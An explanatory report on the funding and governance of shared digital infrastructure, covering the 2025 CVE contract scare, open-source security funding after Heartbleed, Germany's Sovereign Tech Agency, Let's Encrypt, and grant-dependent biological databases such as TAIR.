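The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known software flaw a single number, and the AI Incident Database partly modelled its own numbering on this system. Hundreds of organisations assign CVE numbers, but the nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs the central system and a single US agency pays for it. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The agency extended the contract overnight and the programme never stopped. Within days, several groups had announced or launched alternatives, but none has replaced it.

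### How a flaw gets its number

Someone who finds a flaw in Windows can report it to Microsoft, which is one of the programme's CVE Numbering Authorities. Microsoft reserves a number, such as CVE-2024-43573, which both can use while Microsoft works on a fix. It later publishes a record describing the flaw and the products it affects in a free public list. Scanners, patching tools and security warnings use these numbers, so a hospital can tell that an alert from its scanner and a notice from its software supplier concern the same flaw.

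The numbering authorities include software companies, national agencies and firms that pay people to find bugs. The programme had 453 of them in spring 2025 and more than 530 by August 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026). The authorities do most of the daily work with their own staff. MITRE registers new authorities, provides the online systems for reserving numbers and publishing records, and assigns numbers itself when no other authority covers a product. It also owns the CVE trademark, according to the CVE Program's contact page.

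The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, pays MITRE for this work. (CISA is unrelated to CAISSI, the AI testing centre.) A board drawn mostly from software and security companies advises on policy, but MITRE makes the final decisions. The programme has hundreds of contributors, but CISA is its only sponsor. If the central system stopped, the authorities would still have staff and new flaws to record, but no shared list where they could publish those flaws.

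### 15 and 16 April 2025

On Tuesday 15 April, MITRE vice-president Yosry Barsoum wrote to the CVE board that the programme's "current contracting pathway" would expire the next day. He warned that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. The letter leaked almost at once. Beardsley, who sat on the board, recalls in *CVE Marches On* (2025) that he heard about it in about a dozen chat groups before he saw the email.

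MITRE told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that the existing list would stay online but that it would add no new flaws to it after 16 April. In a statement quoted by the security company ThreatDown, a CISA spokesperson said that the contract "will lapse after April 16th" and that the agency was working urgently to limit the effects.

That night CISA exercised an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months, and told the press the next day. On the morning of 16 April, before the news had spread, several board members announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit they hoped would take over the programme. Its website was less than a day old and contained only a press release, though its backers had been planning for a year, according to eSecurity Planet's *Funding Crisis Averted* (2025). By CISA's account, it exercised the option before the launch, so the launch can't have prompted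 the extension.

A real lapse would have done little harm on the first day. The list already held more than 274,000 flaws, and copies were available on the code-sharing site GitHub. The harm would have grown as new flaws went unlisted. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports a forecast of 96,000 new records for 2026, partly because AI is helping researchers find flaws faster. At that rate, a one-month gap would keep about 8,000 flaws off the list, and companies that rely on it to decide what to fix first could leave some of them open to attackers.

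### What the contract was worth

The $57.8 million reported in the press is the contract's maximum value over 23 months, or about $30 million a year. HigherGov's *70RSAT20D00000001-70RCSJ24FR0000018*, a public record of the order, lists a first period from 17 April 2024 to 16 April 2025 and an option that extended it to 16 March 2026. CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE* called the $57.8 million the programme's current cost, but the order also covered a related catalogue of common types of software weakness, and engineering and purchasing advice for CISA.

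The site has records of two other CISA-funded orders. HigherGov's *70RSAT20D00000001-70RCSJ23FR0000014* covers the previous year, and HigherGov's *DOCSB134114CQ0010-1333ND25FNB770134* covers an order that began during the extension:

| Period | Maximum | Committed | Work covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 to April 2024 | $24.7 million | $18.2 million | CVE, the weakness catalogue and engineering advice |
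| April 2024 to April 2025, with an option to March 2026 | $57.8 million | $24.2 million by 16 April 2025 | The same |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | $8.2 million | $8.2 million | CVE support |

Only the last order was limited to CVE, but it overlapped with the larger order for more than six months and may have covered only part of the work. CVE alone therefore probably costs between $8 million and $30 million a year. Even $30 million is small for a service that security teams around the world use, and a few large software companies could easily pay it.

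### Late paperwork or a shortage of money

CISA's acting head of cybersecurity later wrote in *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* that there had been "no funding issue" but "a contract administration issue", which CISA had resolved before the contract lapsed.

The contract record partly supports him. The option already existed and the order was still $33.6 million below its maximum, so CISA did not have to negotiate a new agreement overnight. But the maximum only limited what CISA could spend, and the agency still had to find funds to commit. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* reported that Barsoum thanked the agency for identifying "incremental funding", which could describe either a routine instalment or a last-minute search for money.

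Other evidence suggests that the programme had long had a weak claim on CISA's budget. People close to it told KrebsOnSecurity that its funding had previously stayed undecided until the last minute. Pete Allor, a board member who co-founded the CVE Foundation, later said that CVE used to compete with other projects for whatever CISA had left over. CISA could have had enough money overall and still have set none aside for CVE until the deadline. CISA wanted the work to continue, and the failure was its delay. Signing the contract late would have stopped new records just as a lack of money would.

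The CVE Foundation's founders described in their press release a longstanding concern about the sustainability and neutrality of a global resource "tied to a single government sponsor". Their objection to relying on one sponsor holds even if Hartman is right, because an administrative mistake at one agency can threaten the whole programme only when no other funder is paying. Two weeks after the extension, board member Kent Landfield said in *Nonprofit foundation seeks to ensure funding for vulnerability database amid CISA turbulence* (Livesay, 2025) that the problem was "not solved". He said one organisation still paid for everything, although others had asked how they could help.

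In late May, representatives of the numbering authorities also named stable funding as a top concern, and the CVE Board (2025) agreed to send CISA a list of questions about money and governance.

### A weaker agency

CISA was shrinking during these events. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* reports that the agency has lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 through buyouts and budget cuts. The president's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million more and as many as 766 full-time jobs. CISA's acting director has since told staff that the agency plans to hire more than 300 people, enough to replace only some of those who left.

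The cuts matter to CVE even if its own budget is safe, because CISA needs staff to manage the contract, attend board meetings and renew the funding on time. In October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was leaving. MITRE had also laid off more than 400 employees by April 2025, partly because of cuts to other federal contracts.

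### After the extension ran out

The extension ended on 16 March 2026 without a second crisis. CISA and MITRE had already renegotiated the contract, according to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026). Its sources said CVE appeared to have moved from optional spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. Allor called this "a huge change" because CISA would now fund CVE before dividing up the rest.

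A protected budget line makes managers less likely to forget the programme or spend its money elsewhere. It offers much less protection if Congress cuts CISA's whole budget or a future director changes the agency's priorities. CVE's concentration index, counting only cash for the central system, is still 1.

The new contract's terms are secret, even from the board, so outsiders cannot tell how long the present money will last. At its January meeting, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there would be no "funding cliff" in March and operations were funded well beyond then. A member asked again to see the contract, and MITRE's staff again said they could not provide it. The assurance was less informative than it sounded, because the $8.2 million order already ran to the end of August and would have kept at least some of the work going past March. As issued, that order had no option to extend, but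 the programme was still running in the autumn, so CISA must have extended or replaced the order, or paid for the work under another agreement.

In September 2026 CISA published a plan for what it called a "Quality Era", covering the programme's governance, participation, technology and records. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found experts supportive but sceptical. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, said nothing in the plan would fix the programme's biggest problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records don't name the affected software in machine-readable form. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but doesn't publish the results. Stable funding evidently hasn't settled the argument over how well CISA and MITRE run the programme.

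### The CVE Foundation's money and members

The CVE Foundation says its first members were a significant subset of the official CVE board. Other long-standing participants soon joined them. The foundation is a US charity incorporated in Washington State. Its *Join us in strengthening the future of CVE* (June 2025) reported that it was still arranging money from several sources and completing its charity registration. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page says that many entities should fund CVE so that no single funder can bring it down.

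A commentary on Energy Central claimed that the foundation had lined up more than enough money to take over the contract. The claim deserves caution because the foundation's own pages describe funding from several sources as a goal, not something it already has. But it is conceivable, given Landfield's remark about offers of help and the modest sums involved.

The foundation would still have to choose who pays. A reader of KrebsOnSecurity suggested charging software companies for each CVE number. At 96,000 records a year, the average charge would be about $85 if the programme costs $8.2 million and about $310 if it costs $30 million. Most companies could afford that, but those that look hard for their own flaws and disclose them would pay the most, and some might respond by requesting fewer numbers. A flat membership fee based on company size, like the one MLCommons charges, would remove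 that incentive to request fewer.

By March 2026 the foundation was reconsidering its plans. "Why wrestle the horse to the ground when I can use it bridled?" Allor asked. If CISA pays reliably and listens to the board, the foundation's members can get much of what they want without taking over the programme. The foundation may also have prompted CISA to treat the programme better, since an agency that wants to keep a programme has more reason to do so when somebody else offers to run it. The evidence for this is mostly the timing, and CISA had other reasons to act, including complaints from foreign governments.

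### A proposal to put CVE into law

Existing law allows CISA to run the CVE programme but does not require it to (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). In June 2026 Representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill to change this. Beardsley (2026) explains the details in a post for the security company runZero.

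The amendment would put CISA formally in charge of the programme, which it now only sponsors. Money that Congress appropriated for CVE would remain available until CISA spent it, instead of expiring at the end of a fiscal year, which would help if Congress passed a budget late. This might not have prevented the 2025 scare, because by CISA's account the money was available but the paperwork was late. The amendment would also let CISA accept voluntary contributions from abroad, which could give the programme its first regular funders besides the US Treasury.

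In return, the US government would gain more control. The present board has 21 full members and three liaisons, and CISA appoints none of them other than its own. The new board would have at most 15 members, and CISA's director would appoint everyone without a permanent seat. The director could remove a member only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Beardsley says he is "desperate" for a board with real authority over MITRE, but he fears that overt American control would encourage other countries to build their own numbering systems. He also notes that other countries cooperate readily with NASA and with NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, although both are plainly part of the US government.

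The House never voted on the amendment. On 30 June it rejected the procedural rule for debating the defence bill, and the amendment was still stalled in August. That month, officials warned Congress against setting rules too rigid for a programme that has to adapt.

### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

NIST, the measurement agency that houses CAISI, copies each CVE record into its National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add a score for the flaw's severity. A company with thousands of unpatched flaws uses these scores to decide which to fix first. Many security products take their information from this database instead of directly from the CVE list.

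NIST began falling behind on CVE submissions in 2024, a year before the scare over MITRE's contract. By spring 2025 its analysts were working at the same pace as a year earlier, but submissions had risen by 32% and NIST was still short of money and staff. Even if the analysts had only just kept up before the rise, a year of submissions at the new rate would have left them with almost four months of unfinished work, and they already had a backlog. From 2020 to 2025, submissions rose by 263%.

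Users could lose out even if NIST's output held steady, because its budget did not keep up with the growing work. In April 2025, The Stack judged that NIST's database was arguably in a worse crisis than CVE, but the database's crisis caused less alarm because it had no deadline. A flaw without a severity score still has a CVE number, so a security team may not notice that the database is becoming less useful each month.

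Rescuing CVE would not have fixed NIST's vulnerability database, because even a CVE Foundation with ten funders would still have passed its records to understaffed analysts at NIST. CISA and NIST belong to different departments, but both depend on the US Treasury, so funding cuts at one are more likely to coincide with cuts at the other. CISA also adds risk information to some records through its Vulnrichment project, which gives users another source but increases their reliance on CISA. Numbering authorities could reduce the load on both agencies by supplying severity scores and product details themselves. The CVE programme encourages this, with mixed results.

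### Alternatives in Europe and elsewhere

The alternatives appeared quickly because much of the work was already done. The CVE Foundation's founders knew the programme from the inside, and anyone could copy the public list. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was already a numbering authority when it launched the European Vulnerability Database that spring. The Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL) launched GCVE, a decentralised scheme for identifying flaws. In *MITRE-geddon Averted, But Fragility In CVE Processes Remains*, written the same week, Forrester also expected commercial vulnerability catalogues to gain customers.

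Setting up a database is much easier than persuading everyone to use its numbers. If a single software company left CVE, its customers' scanners would miss its flaws. If a single scanner maker left, it could no longer match its results to other companies' warnings. Each has a strong reason to stay as long as the others do. A long interruption would have changed that, because users would have needed another source of new numbers, but the contract was extended before anyone had to choose one.

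Most of the alternatives also build on CVE. The European database still relies on CVE numbers, and ENISA has since taken on a larger role in the programme as a "Root", an organisation that recruits and supervises numbering authorities. VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. The CVE Foundation wanted to move the existing programme to a new home, not compete with it. Only GCVE can number flaws without MITRE, and using it means accepting identifiers from many sources.

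Rival numbering systems would take up users' time and leave some of them exposed. Forrester warned that researchers might have to report the same flaw to several institutions, and that some catalogues would charge for information that is now free. Somebody would also have to match the entries that describe the same flaw in different systems. If two systems each listed the same 96,000 flaws a year and software correctly matched 95% of them, 4,800 would be left to match by hand. At ten minutes each, this would take 800 hours, or about five months of one person's work. Every security company would have to repeat that work unless they shared their results, and each missed match could leave a customer exposed to a flaw it thought it had fixed.

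European governments may decide that independence is worth the disruption. CSO Online reports early discussions about amending the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, to refer to an identifier managed by ENISA instead of CVE. A legal requirement could succeed where voluntary alternatives have not, because companies that sell in Europe would have to use the European number whatever others used. ENISA could limit the disruption by linking each of its identifiers to the matching CVE number. Users would then have a second system ready if MITRE's stopped.

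ENISA or the CVE Foundation could also provide a backup without creating a second set of numbers. Either could keep a working copy of MITRE's publishing system and take over if the money ran out, while numbering authorities carried on as before. Whoever took over would need MITRE's permission to use the CVE name. CISA could settle this in advance by requiring MITRE to hand over the name and the systems to an agreed successor. The contract is secret, so the board can't check whether it already includes this requirement.

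## Open-source security after Heartbleed

The CVE programme has one sponsor, but many of the software projects whose flaws it catalogues have had none. OpenSSL, a free encryption library, had no sponsor until April 2014, when a flaw called Heartbleed put a large share of the web at risk and technology companies began to fund open-source security jointly. They have raised more money since, though unpaid volunteers still maintain much of the software.

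### OpenSSL before April 2014

Websites use OpenSSL to encrypt what they exchange with visitors. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (Walden, 2020) cites an estimate that Heartbleed left 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites open to attack. OpenSSL was also the default encryption library on Android, and manufacturers shipped more than a billion Android devices in 2014. Yet the OpenSSL Software Foundation, which raised funds for the project, received only about $2,000 a year in donations. ACM Queue calculated that this would buy about 20 hours of a good programmer's time to maintain more than half a million lines of code.

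The foundation also sold technical support and programming, though its total income never exceeded $1 million a year. Its president, Steve Marquess, wrote in an April 2014 essay (reproduced by Zeus News) that most customers paid for specific features and very few paid for reviewing or tidying the existing code. The foundation had about $100,000 of signed contracts that none of its few qualified developers had time to work on. Marquess counted one full-time developer and wanted at least six. Almost 1,500 reported problems were waiting for attention, and the project had no policy for handling security flaws.

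Heartbleed was a mistake in a minor feature that checks whether a connection is still open. One computer sends another a short message and states its length, and the other sends the message back. The faulty code did not check the stated length. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was far longer, and receive whatever came next in the other computer's memory. Each request could reveal up to 64 kilobytes, according to ADTmag's *Learning from Heartbleed* (2014), which could include passwords or the secret keys that prove a website's identity.

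The error went unnoticed for two years. Marquess pointed out that a respected programmer had written the code, and that companies and governments with huge resources had also missed the error. More money might not have prevented Heartbleed, but six full-time developers would have had a better chance of finding it than one would.

### The Core Infrastructure Initiative

In the week after the news broke, about 200 people gave OpenSSL roughly $9,000 in total. Marquess thought the companies and governments that relied on the software should pay instead, and companies soon did. On 24 April the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative (CII). Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years, according to an Ars Technica report that MacSurfer reproduced.

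By the end of May the CII had raised $5.4 million (Kerner, 2014). That equals 18 pledges of $300,000, which fits the original 13 companies plus the five that joined in May (Linux Foundation, 2014). Equal pledges from 18 companies give a concentration index of 0.056, so losing one company would have reduced the initiative's income by only 6%. But the pledges came to just $1.8 million a year for all the projects the initiative supported. OpenSSL had to share the first round with OpenSSH, which secures remote logins, and the Network Time Protocol, which keeps computers' clocks accurate.

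The CII paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit, and other donations paid for two more developers. By December 2014 the project had grown from two main developers to fifteen members, four of them full-time. Walden measured what changed:

| Measure | Before Heartbleed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the code per month | About 46 | About 169 |
| People contributing per month | About 7 | About 21 |
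| Security flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–16, then 7 in 2017–19 |
| Average severity of those flaws, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3, then 4.2 |
| Automated tests | Fewer than 50 | 152 |

The jump in reported flaws was a good sign. Only five of the 91 flaws reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so developers were mostly fixing old mistakes.

Walden's study has no comparison project, so it can't separate the effects of money and publicity. Heartbleed also attracted volunteers, though 60% of the new contributors made only one change. Google's free testing service, which feeds programs random input until they fail, found nine of the 16 flaws whose method of discovery was recorded. The audit team found only one flaw, according to the record. Hiring full-time developers was probably the most valuable use of the money, because somebody had to check the volunteers' work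 and fix the flaws the tests found.

Most of the improvements lasted until at least the end of 2019, more than two years after the original three-year pledges ended. Simpler code and better tests remain useful after a grant runs out, though someone still has to review new contributions. Google reduced its dependence on OpenSSL by building a separate version, BoringSSL, for Android and Chrome, something few other users had the resources to do.

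### The $150 million plan

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) replaced the CII in 2020. It is also part of the Linux Foundation and, like MLCommons, has mostly industry members. In October 2021 it raised $10 million from companies including Amazon, Google, Intel and JPMorgan Chase, according to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021).

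Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, came to light two months later. Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record their activity. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. The White House called in technology companies, and in May 2022 the two foundations published a ten-part plan to secure open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the foundations hoped the plan would speed up fixes for flaws like Log4Shell.

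The plan needed about $150 million over two years. According to the Linux Foundation, Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware pledged just over $30 million in total, about a fifth of that amount. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security* reports that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promised $10 million, or about a third of the pledges. Even if the other five companies split the rest equally, the funding would be no more diverse than if five companies had each pledged the same amount.

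Some companies also offered staff. Google created a team of engineers to help maintain important projects, and the team's work could be worth more than a cash pledge. But Google employs those engineers and can move them to other work whenever its priorities change.

Much less money reached projects through Alpha-Omega, a grant programme that AWS, Google and Microsoft have supported since 2022. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants worth over $20 million in total, about a seventh of the $150 million that the 2022 plan sought, in twice the time. The gap suggests that the companies were willing to put far less than $150 million into a shared fund, but it does not prove that they broke their pledges, because they may have spent other money on the plan's goals.

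### AI companies as sponsors

Alpha-Omega now has an annual budget of more than $7 million. Its backers are Anthropic, AWS, Citi, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2026, all of them except Citi contributed to $12.5 million in new funding, which Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF manage together (Linux Foundation, 2026).

AWS gave $2.5 million of the $12.5 million total, or 20%. The announcement names seven funders, but they count as five because Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft owns GitHub. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* also lists five, treating Microsoft and GitHub as one. Five contributions of $2.5 million would add up to the total, so the shares were probably equal, which would give a concentration index of 0.2.

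Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, so a slump in AI could lead all five of these funders to cut their giving in the same year. Citi, a bank, is Alpha-Omega's only current backer from outside the technology industry.

The AI companies are also paying to address a problem that their products helped create. AI models can now find software flaws quickly, and AWS reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious ones in open-source projects in a first round of research. People also use AI to send maintainers large numbers of worthless reports. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* reports that the CVE programme had published 88,601 flaws in 2026 by 29 October, 125% more than by the same date in 2025. Somebody has to check every report, including the false ones, to find the real flaws before fixing them.

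It is fair for companies whose models add to this work to help pay for it, but their contributions are voluntary and don't rise with the number of reports. If half of those 88,601 flaws were in open-source software, $12.5 million would be about $280 per flaw, which would buy a little over an hour of work at the $250 an hour that OpenSSL's developers charged in 2014. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said in the March announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem. He thought maintainers also needed practical help sorting the reports.

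### Log4Shell, xz and the limits of choosing projects

The Log4Shell flaw in Log4j and a later attack on a program called xz exposed a weakness in this way of funding security. A committee can fund only the projects it knows to be important and fragile. The CII chose OpenSSL after its failure made headlines, and neither Log4j nor xz was in the first round. Volunteers maintained Log4j even though it belonged to the Apache Software Foundation, a well-known organisation with corporate sponsors.

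The xz case was a deliberate attack. Most versions of Linux include xz, which compresses files, and one unpaid person had maintained it for years. From late 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish new versions and in early 2024 hid a backdoor in one. The backdoor could have let an attacker into many of the world's servers. A Microsoft engineer discovered it by chance in March while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower, before most Linux users had installed the affected version.

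*Measuring the Invisible* (Domenech Burin, 2026) cites Heartbleed and the xz backdoor as consequences of poor maintenance. Funding could have paid for a trusted second maintainer for xz, which would have made Jia Tan's offer of help less attractive. But a careless funder could have made things worse by paying Jia Tan, who was an obvious choice as the project's most active helper. A funder would have had to check Jia Tan's identity, which open-source projects rarely do for contributors.

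The CII's founders wanted to stop paying for security only after a crisis. The four largest rounds of joint funding suggest that they partly succeeded:

| Date | What prompted it | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | Heartbleed | $5.4 million, apparently over three years | 18 companies |
| October 2021 | No single flaw | $10 million | OpenSSF's leading members |
| May 2022 | Log4Shell | Just over $30 million in pledges | Six companies |
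| March 2026 | A flood of AI-generated reports | $12.5 million | Probably five equal funders |

The largest funding round came within months of a crisis, and the next round, four years later, was less than half the size, so attention does seem to fade. But companies gave $10 million before Log4Shell, and Alpha-Omega has made grants steadily since 2022, so companies no longer wait for a disaster before giving any money.

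### Foundations, engineers and volunteers

Alpha-Omega's average grant is under $300,000, and many grants go to organisations that look after a whole programming language or system. In 2025 its grantees included the foundations behind Python, Rust and FreeBSD. The Python Software Foundation used its grant to improve malware detection on the site where programmers download Python packages, which benefits thousands of projects. In May 2026 Alpha-Omega started paying for security engineers to work with the volunteers who run such systems. According to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*, these engineers check reports before passing them on and help write fixes.

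OpenSSF runs more of its own programmes. It completed over 60 security audits in 2025 and enrolled almost 20,000 people in free courses, according to a summary on daily.dev. Both are useful, but an audit also gives maintainers a list of problems to fix, which adds to their work if nobody pays for their time.

The volunteers receive little of this money. According to Alpha-Omega's guide, the people who check reports and write fixes are mostly unpaid. Paying all of them is unrealistic, since Alpha-Omega refers to hundreds of thousands of important projects, and the $12.5 million split among 200,000 projects would be about $62 each. A shared engineer is a better use of the money for most projects, though a small program like xz may need a second long-term maintainer more than occasional expert help.

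### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

Germany pays for maintenance directly. In 2022 its economy ministry launched the Sovereign Tech Fund, which signs contracts with open-source projects for specific work. Contracts are worth at least €50,000, with no upper limit, and last six months to two years. In November 2024 the fund became part of the larger Sovereign Tech Agency, which also pays individual maintainers through a fellowship.

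The fund's budget rose from €11.5 million in 2023 to €17 million in 2024, according to Interoperable Europe. By the time the agency was set to open, the fund had received 500 applications worth €114 million but had made only €23.5 million available, heise online's *More than funding* reported.

All this money comes from one national treasury, so the agency's concentration index is 1. In late 2024 a parliamentary committee voted to raise the fund's 2025 budget to about €19 million, including its bug-fixing programme. heise online's *Budget 2025* notes that the governing coalition supported the increase. That coalition collapsed in November, before parliament had passed the budget. The agency survived the change of government, and by July 2026 the fund's portfolio had grown to 187 projects.

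Domenech Burin, a data scientist at the agency, estimated the effect of its funding on four early recipients: the Python package site, its Ruby equivalent, the Fortran language, and curl, a tool for transferring data. The study compared 12 of their code repositories with a statistical blend of 62 similar ones that the agency had not funded. Relative to that comparison, code changes rose by about 144%, and new bug reports and requests rose by 249%. The study found no statistically significant change in the number of contributors, resolved reports, or new versions.

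Domenech Burin concludes that the fund gets more work out of existing developers without bringing in new ones. The increase in work is well supported but unsurprising, because the agency's contracts pay for code changes. The conclusion about new developers is less certain. The best estimate for resolved reports was an increase of about 127%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. If the conclusion about new developers holds, such contracts would do little for a project that depends on one exhausted person, and the agency's fellowship might suit it better.

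Contracts may still work better than donations. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) cites earlier research in which donations did not consistently lead to more development, perhaps because donors rarely specify what work should be done.

*Ein Europäischer Sovereign Tech Fund* (Reda, 2026) proposes a European fund modelled on the German one. Reda works for GitHub, which would benefit if governments paid to maintain the projects it hosts. A European fund would still protect projects from a German budget cut if it added to the German money rather than replacing it.

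### Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt provides digital certificates, which websites need continuously to offer encrypted connections. A certificate proves to a visitor's browser that it has reached the right address. Certificates used to cost money and take effort to install, but Let's Encrypt has issued them free and automatically since 2015. The nonprofit behind it, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), reports that the service covered 762 million websites in 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier. ISRG (2025) lists a staff of 25.

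Automation makes each additional website very cheap to serve. If each employee cost $350,000 a year, the Institute for Progress's figure for CAISSI, ISRG's staff would cost $8.75 million a year, or just over one cent per website. This estimate includes staff for ISRG's other projects, which account for a large part of its spending. Let's Encrypt also needs a lot of computing equipment, which could raise the true cost, but even three cents per website would be very little.

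ISRG's income in the first ten months of 2025 came from several types of source:

| Type of income | Share |
|---|---|
| Sponsorships | 40% |
| Grants | 24% |
| Contributions | 23% |
| Divvi Up, a privacy service | 9% |
| Interest and dividends | 4% |

If each type of funding came from a single payer, the concentration index would be 0.28. The real figure is probably much lower, because ISRG has many sponsors and receives thousands of donations a year. According to ISRG, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency also gave €1 million in 2026 to prepare Let's Encrypt for quantum computers, which could break present-day encryption. This money is useful partly because it doesn't depend on how well American technology companies are doing.

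Let's Encrypt's sponsors have a practical reason to keep paying. A web hosting company can offer its customers free encryption because Let's Encrypt exists, and would have to buy certificates or issue its own if the service closed. OpenSSL's users had a similar interest before 2014, but they could keep using their copy even if nobody maintained it. Let's Encrypt's certificates expire, so its users would notice very soon if it stopped issuing them.

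Websites that use Let's Encrypt will soon have less time to replace it if it shuts down. Its standard certificates last 90 days, and ISRG advises sites to renew them after about two thirds of that period. A site that follows this advice would have at least 30 days to find another provider if the service stopped today. In February 2028 the standard period will fall to 45 days, leaving as little as 15 days to switch. Shorter periods improve security because a thief can use a stolen key for less time. Other providers accept requests in the same standard format, so switching is technically easy, but they might struggle to take on hundreds of millions of websites in two weeks.

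### The grant that Python's foundation refused

The Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, turned down government money in 2025 because of the conditions attached. In January it had applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $1.5 million to fix weaknesses in Python and its package site. This was its first application for government funding, according to Techzine's *Python Foundation declines substantial grant*. The NSF recommended the project for funding, but the grant agreement contained a new clause.

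The foundation had to promise not to run anything that supported "DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion], or discriminatory equity ideology in violation of" federal law against discrimination. The promise also covered work that the grant would not pay for. TechRadar's *Python rejects $1.5m US government grant to avoid compromising ethics* adds that the NSF could claw back the money if the foundation broke the promise. The foundation's mission includes supporting a diverse community of programmers, and it withdrew.

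The clause is ambiguous. If the words about breaking the law apply to the whole phrase, it bans only programmes that are already illegal, and the foundation could have signed without changing anything. If they apply only to "discriminatory equity ideology", it bans all DEI programmes. The NSF would have been the first to decide which reading applied, possibly after the foundation had spent the money on engineers. If the NSF had chosen the broader reading, the foundation would have had to repay up to $1.5 million, more than a quarter of its annual budget of less than $6 million, or go to court.

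The government could have used this clause to redirect a charity while paying for only part of its work. The foundation could refuse because it had other income and had not yet hired anyone with the grant. An organisation that already relied on the NSF for salaries would have had to choose between accepting the clause and dismissing staff. Python's users still lost the planned security work, at least for a time, although Alpha-Omega and the Sovereign Tech Fund had paid for improvements to the same package site.

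## Scientific databases that lost a funder: TAIR, FlyBase and the Protein Data Bank

Biologists depend on free online databases of genes, proteins and species, and most of these run on research grants that last three to five years. TAIR, a plant database, lost its only large grant and began charging its users. FlyBase, a fruit fly database, lost its grant without warning in 2025 and survived on donations and stopgap funding. The US government has funded the Protein Data Bank continuously since 1971, and since 2003 the database has also had partners outside the US who could keep its archive going.

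### How long databases last

Attwood, Agit and Ellis (2015), in *Longevity of biological databases*, checked what had happened to 326 databases over 18 years. They counted 62.3% as dead and another 14% as archived, meaning no longer updated. Fewer than a quarter were still active, which is what a steady loss of about 8% a year would produce. The survivors mostly had core support from an institution whose main work needed them. Reiser, Berardini and colleagues (2016) point out in *Sustainable funding for biocuration* that the dead and dying databases tended to rely on short-term money such as grants.

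Surveys of other fields found similar losses. *The billion-dollar case for sustaining palaeontology's digital databases* covers 118 databases on fossils and related earth sciences. About 85% of the collectively curated ones lasted less than 15 years, and losses peaked in step with five-year funding cycles. That timing suggests many closed because a grant ended rather than because scientists had stopped needing them. *Towards a catalogue of biodiversity databases* started from a list of 600 and found only 266 that were both accessible and relevant, and 139 of those were up to date in 2017.

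*Databases of ligand-binding pockets and protein-ligand interactions* found 26 of 79 databases completely unavailable, but these closures were not always a loss, since some had closed because another database already did the same job. The Digital Curation Centre quotes a more hopeful estimate by Galperin, who found that only 98 of 1,176 databases had dropped off a list and concluded that useful ones usually survive by changing their funder or host. Staying on a list is weak evidence of survival, since a neglected database can stay online for years. But TAIR and FlyBase fit Galperin's view, because both had thousands of users and survived, though with fewer staff.

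### TAIR's four-year warning

TAIR (The Arabidopsis Information Resource) is a database of the genes of *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small plant that biologists use as a laboratory standard. Its curators, all trained biologists, read new papers and enter the findings in a standard form, so researchers can look up a gene instead of searching the roughly 4,000 articles on Arabidopsis published each year. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for almost all of this work from 1999. The journalist Bob Grant reported in *Plant Data, for a Price* that the NSF's support was at one time $1.6 million a year.

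In 2009 the NSF renewed TAIR's funding for the last time. It paid the full amount for one year, then 75%, 50% and 25% over the next three, and stopped in August 2013. Grantome lists a total of $4.17 million, which implies a first payment of about $1.67 million. According to TAIR's *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions* (2013), the NSF had no way to fund the running costs of a long-lived database. NSF rules also prevented officials from reading users' letters of support until they had made their decision, so the letters could not have saved the grant.

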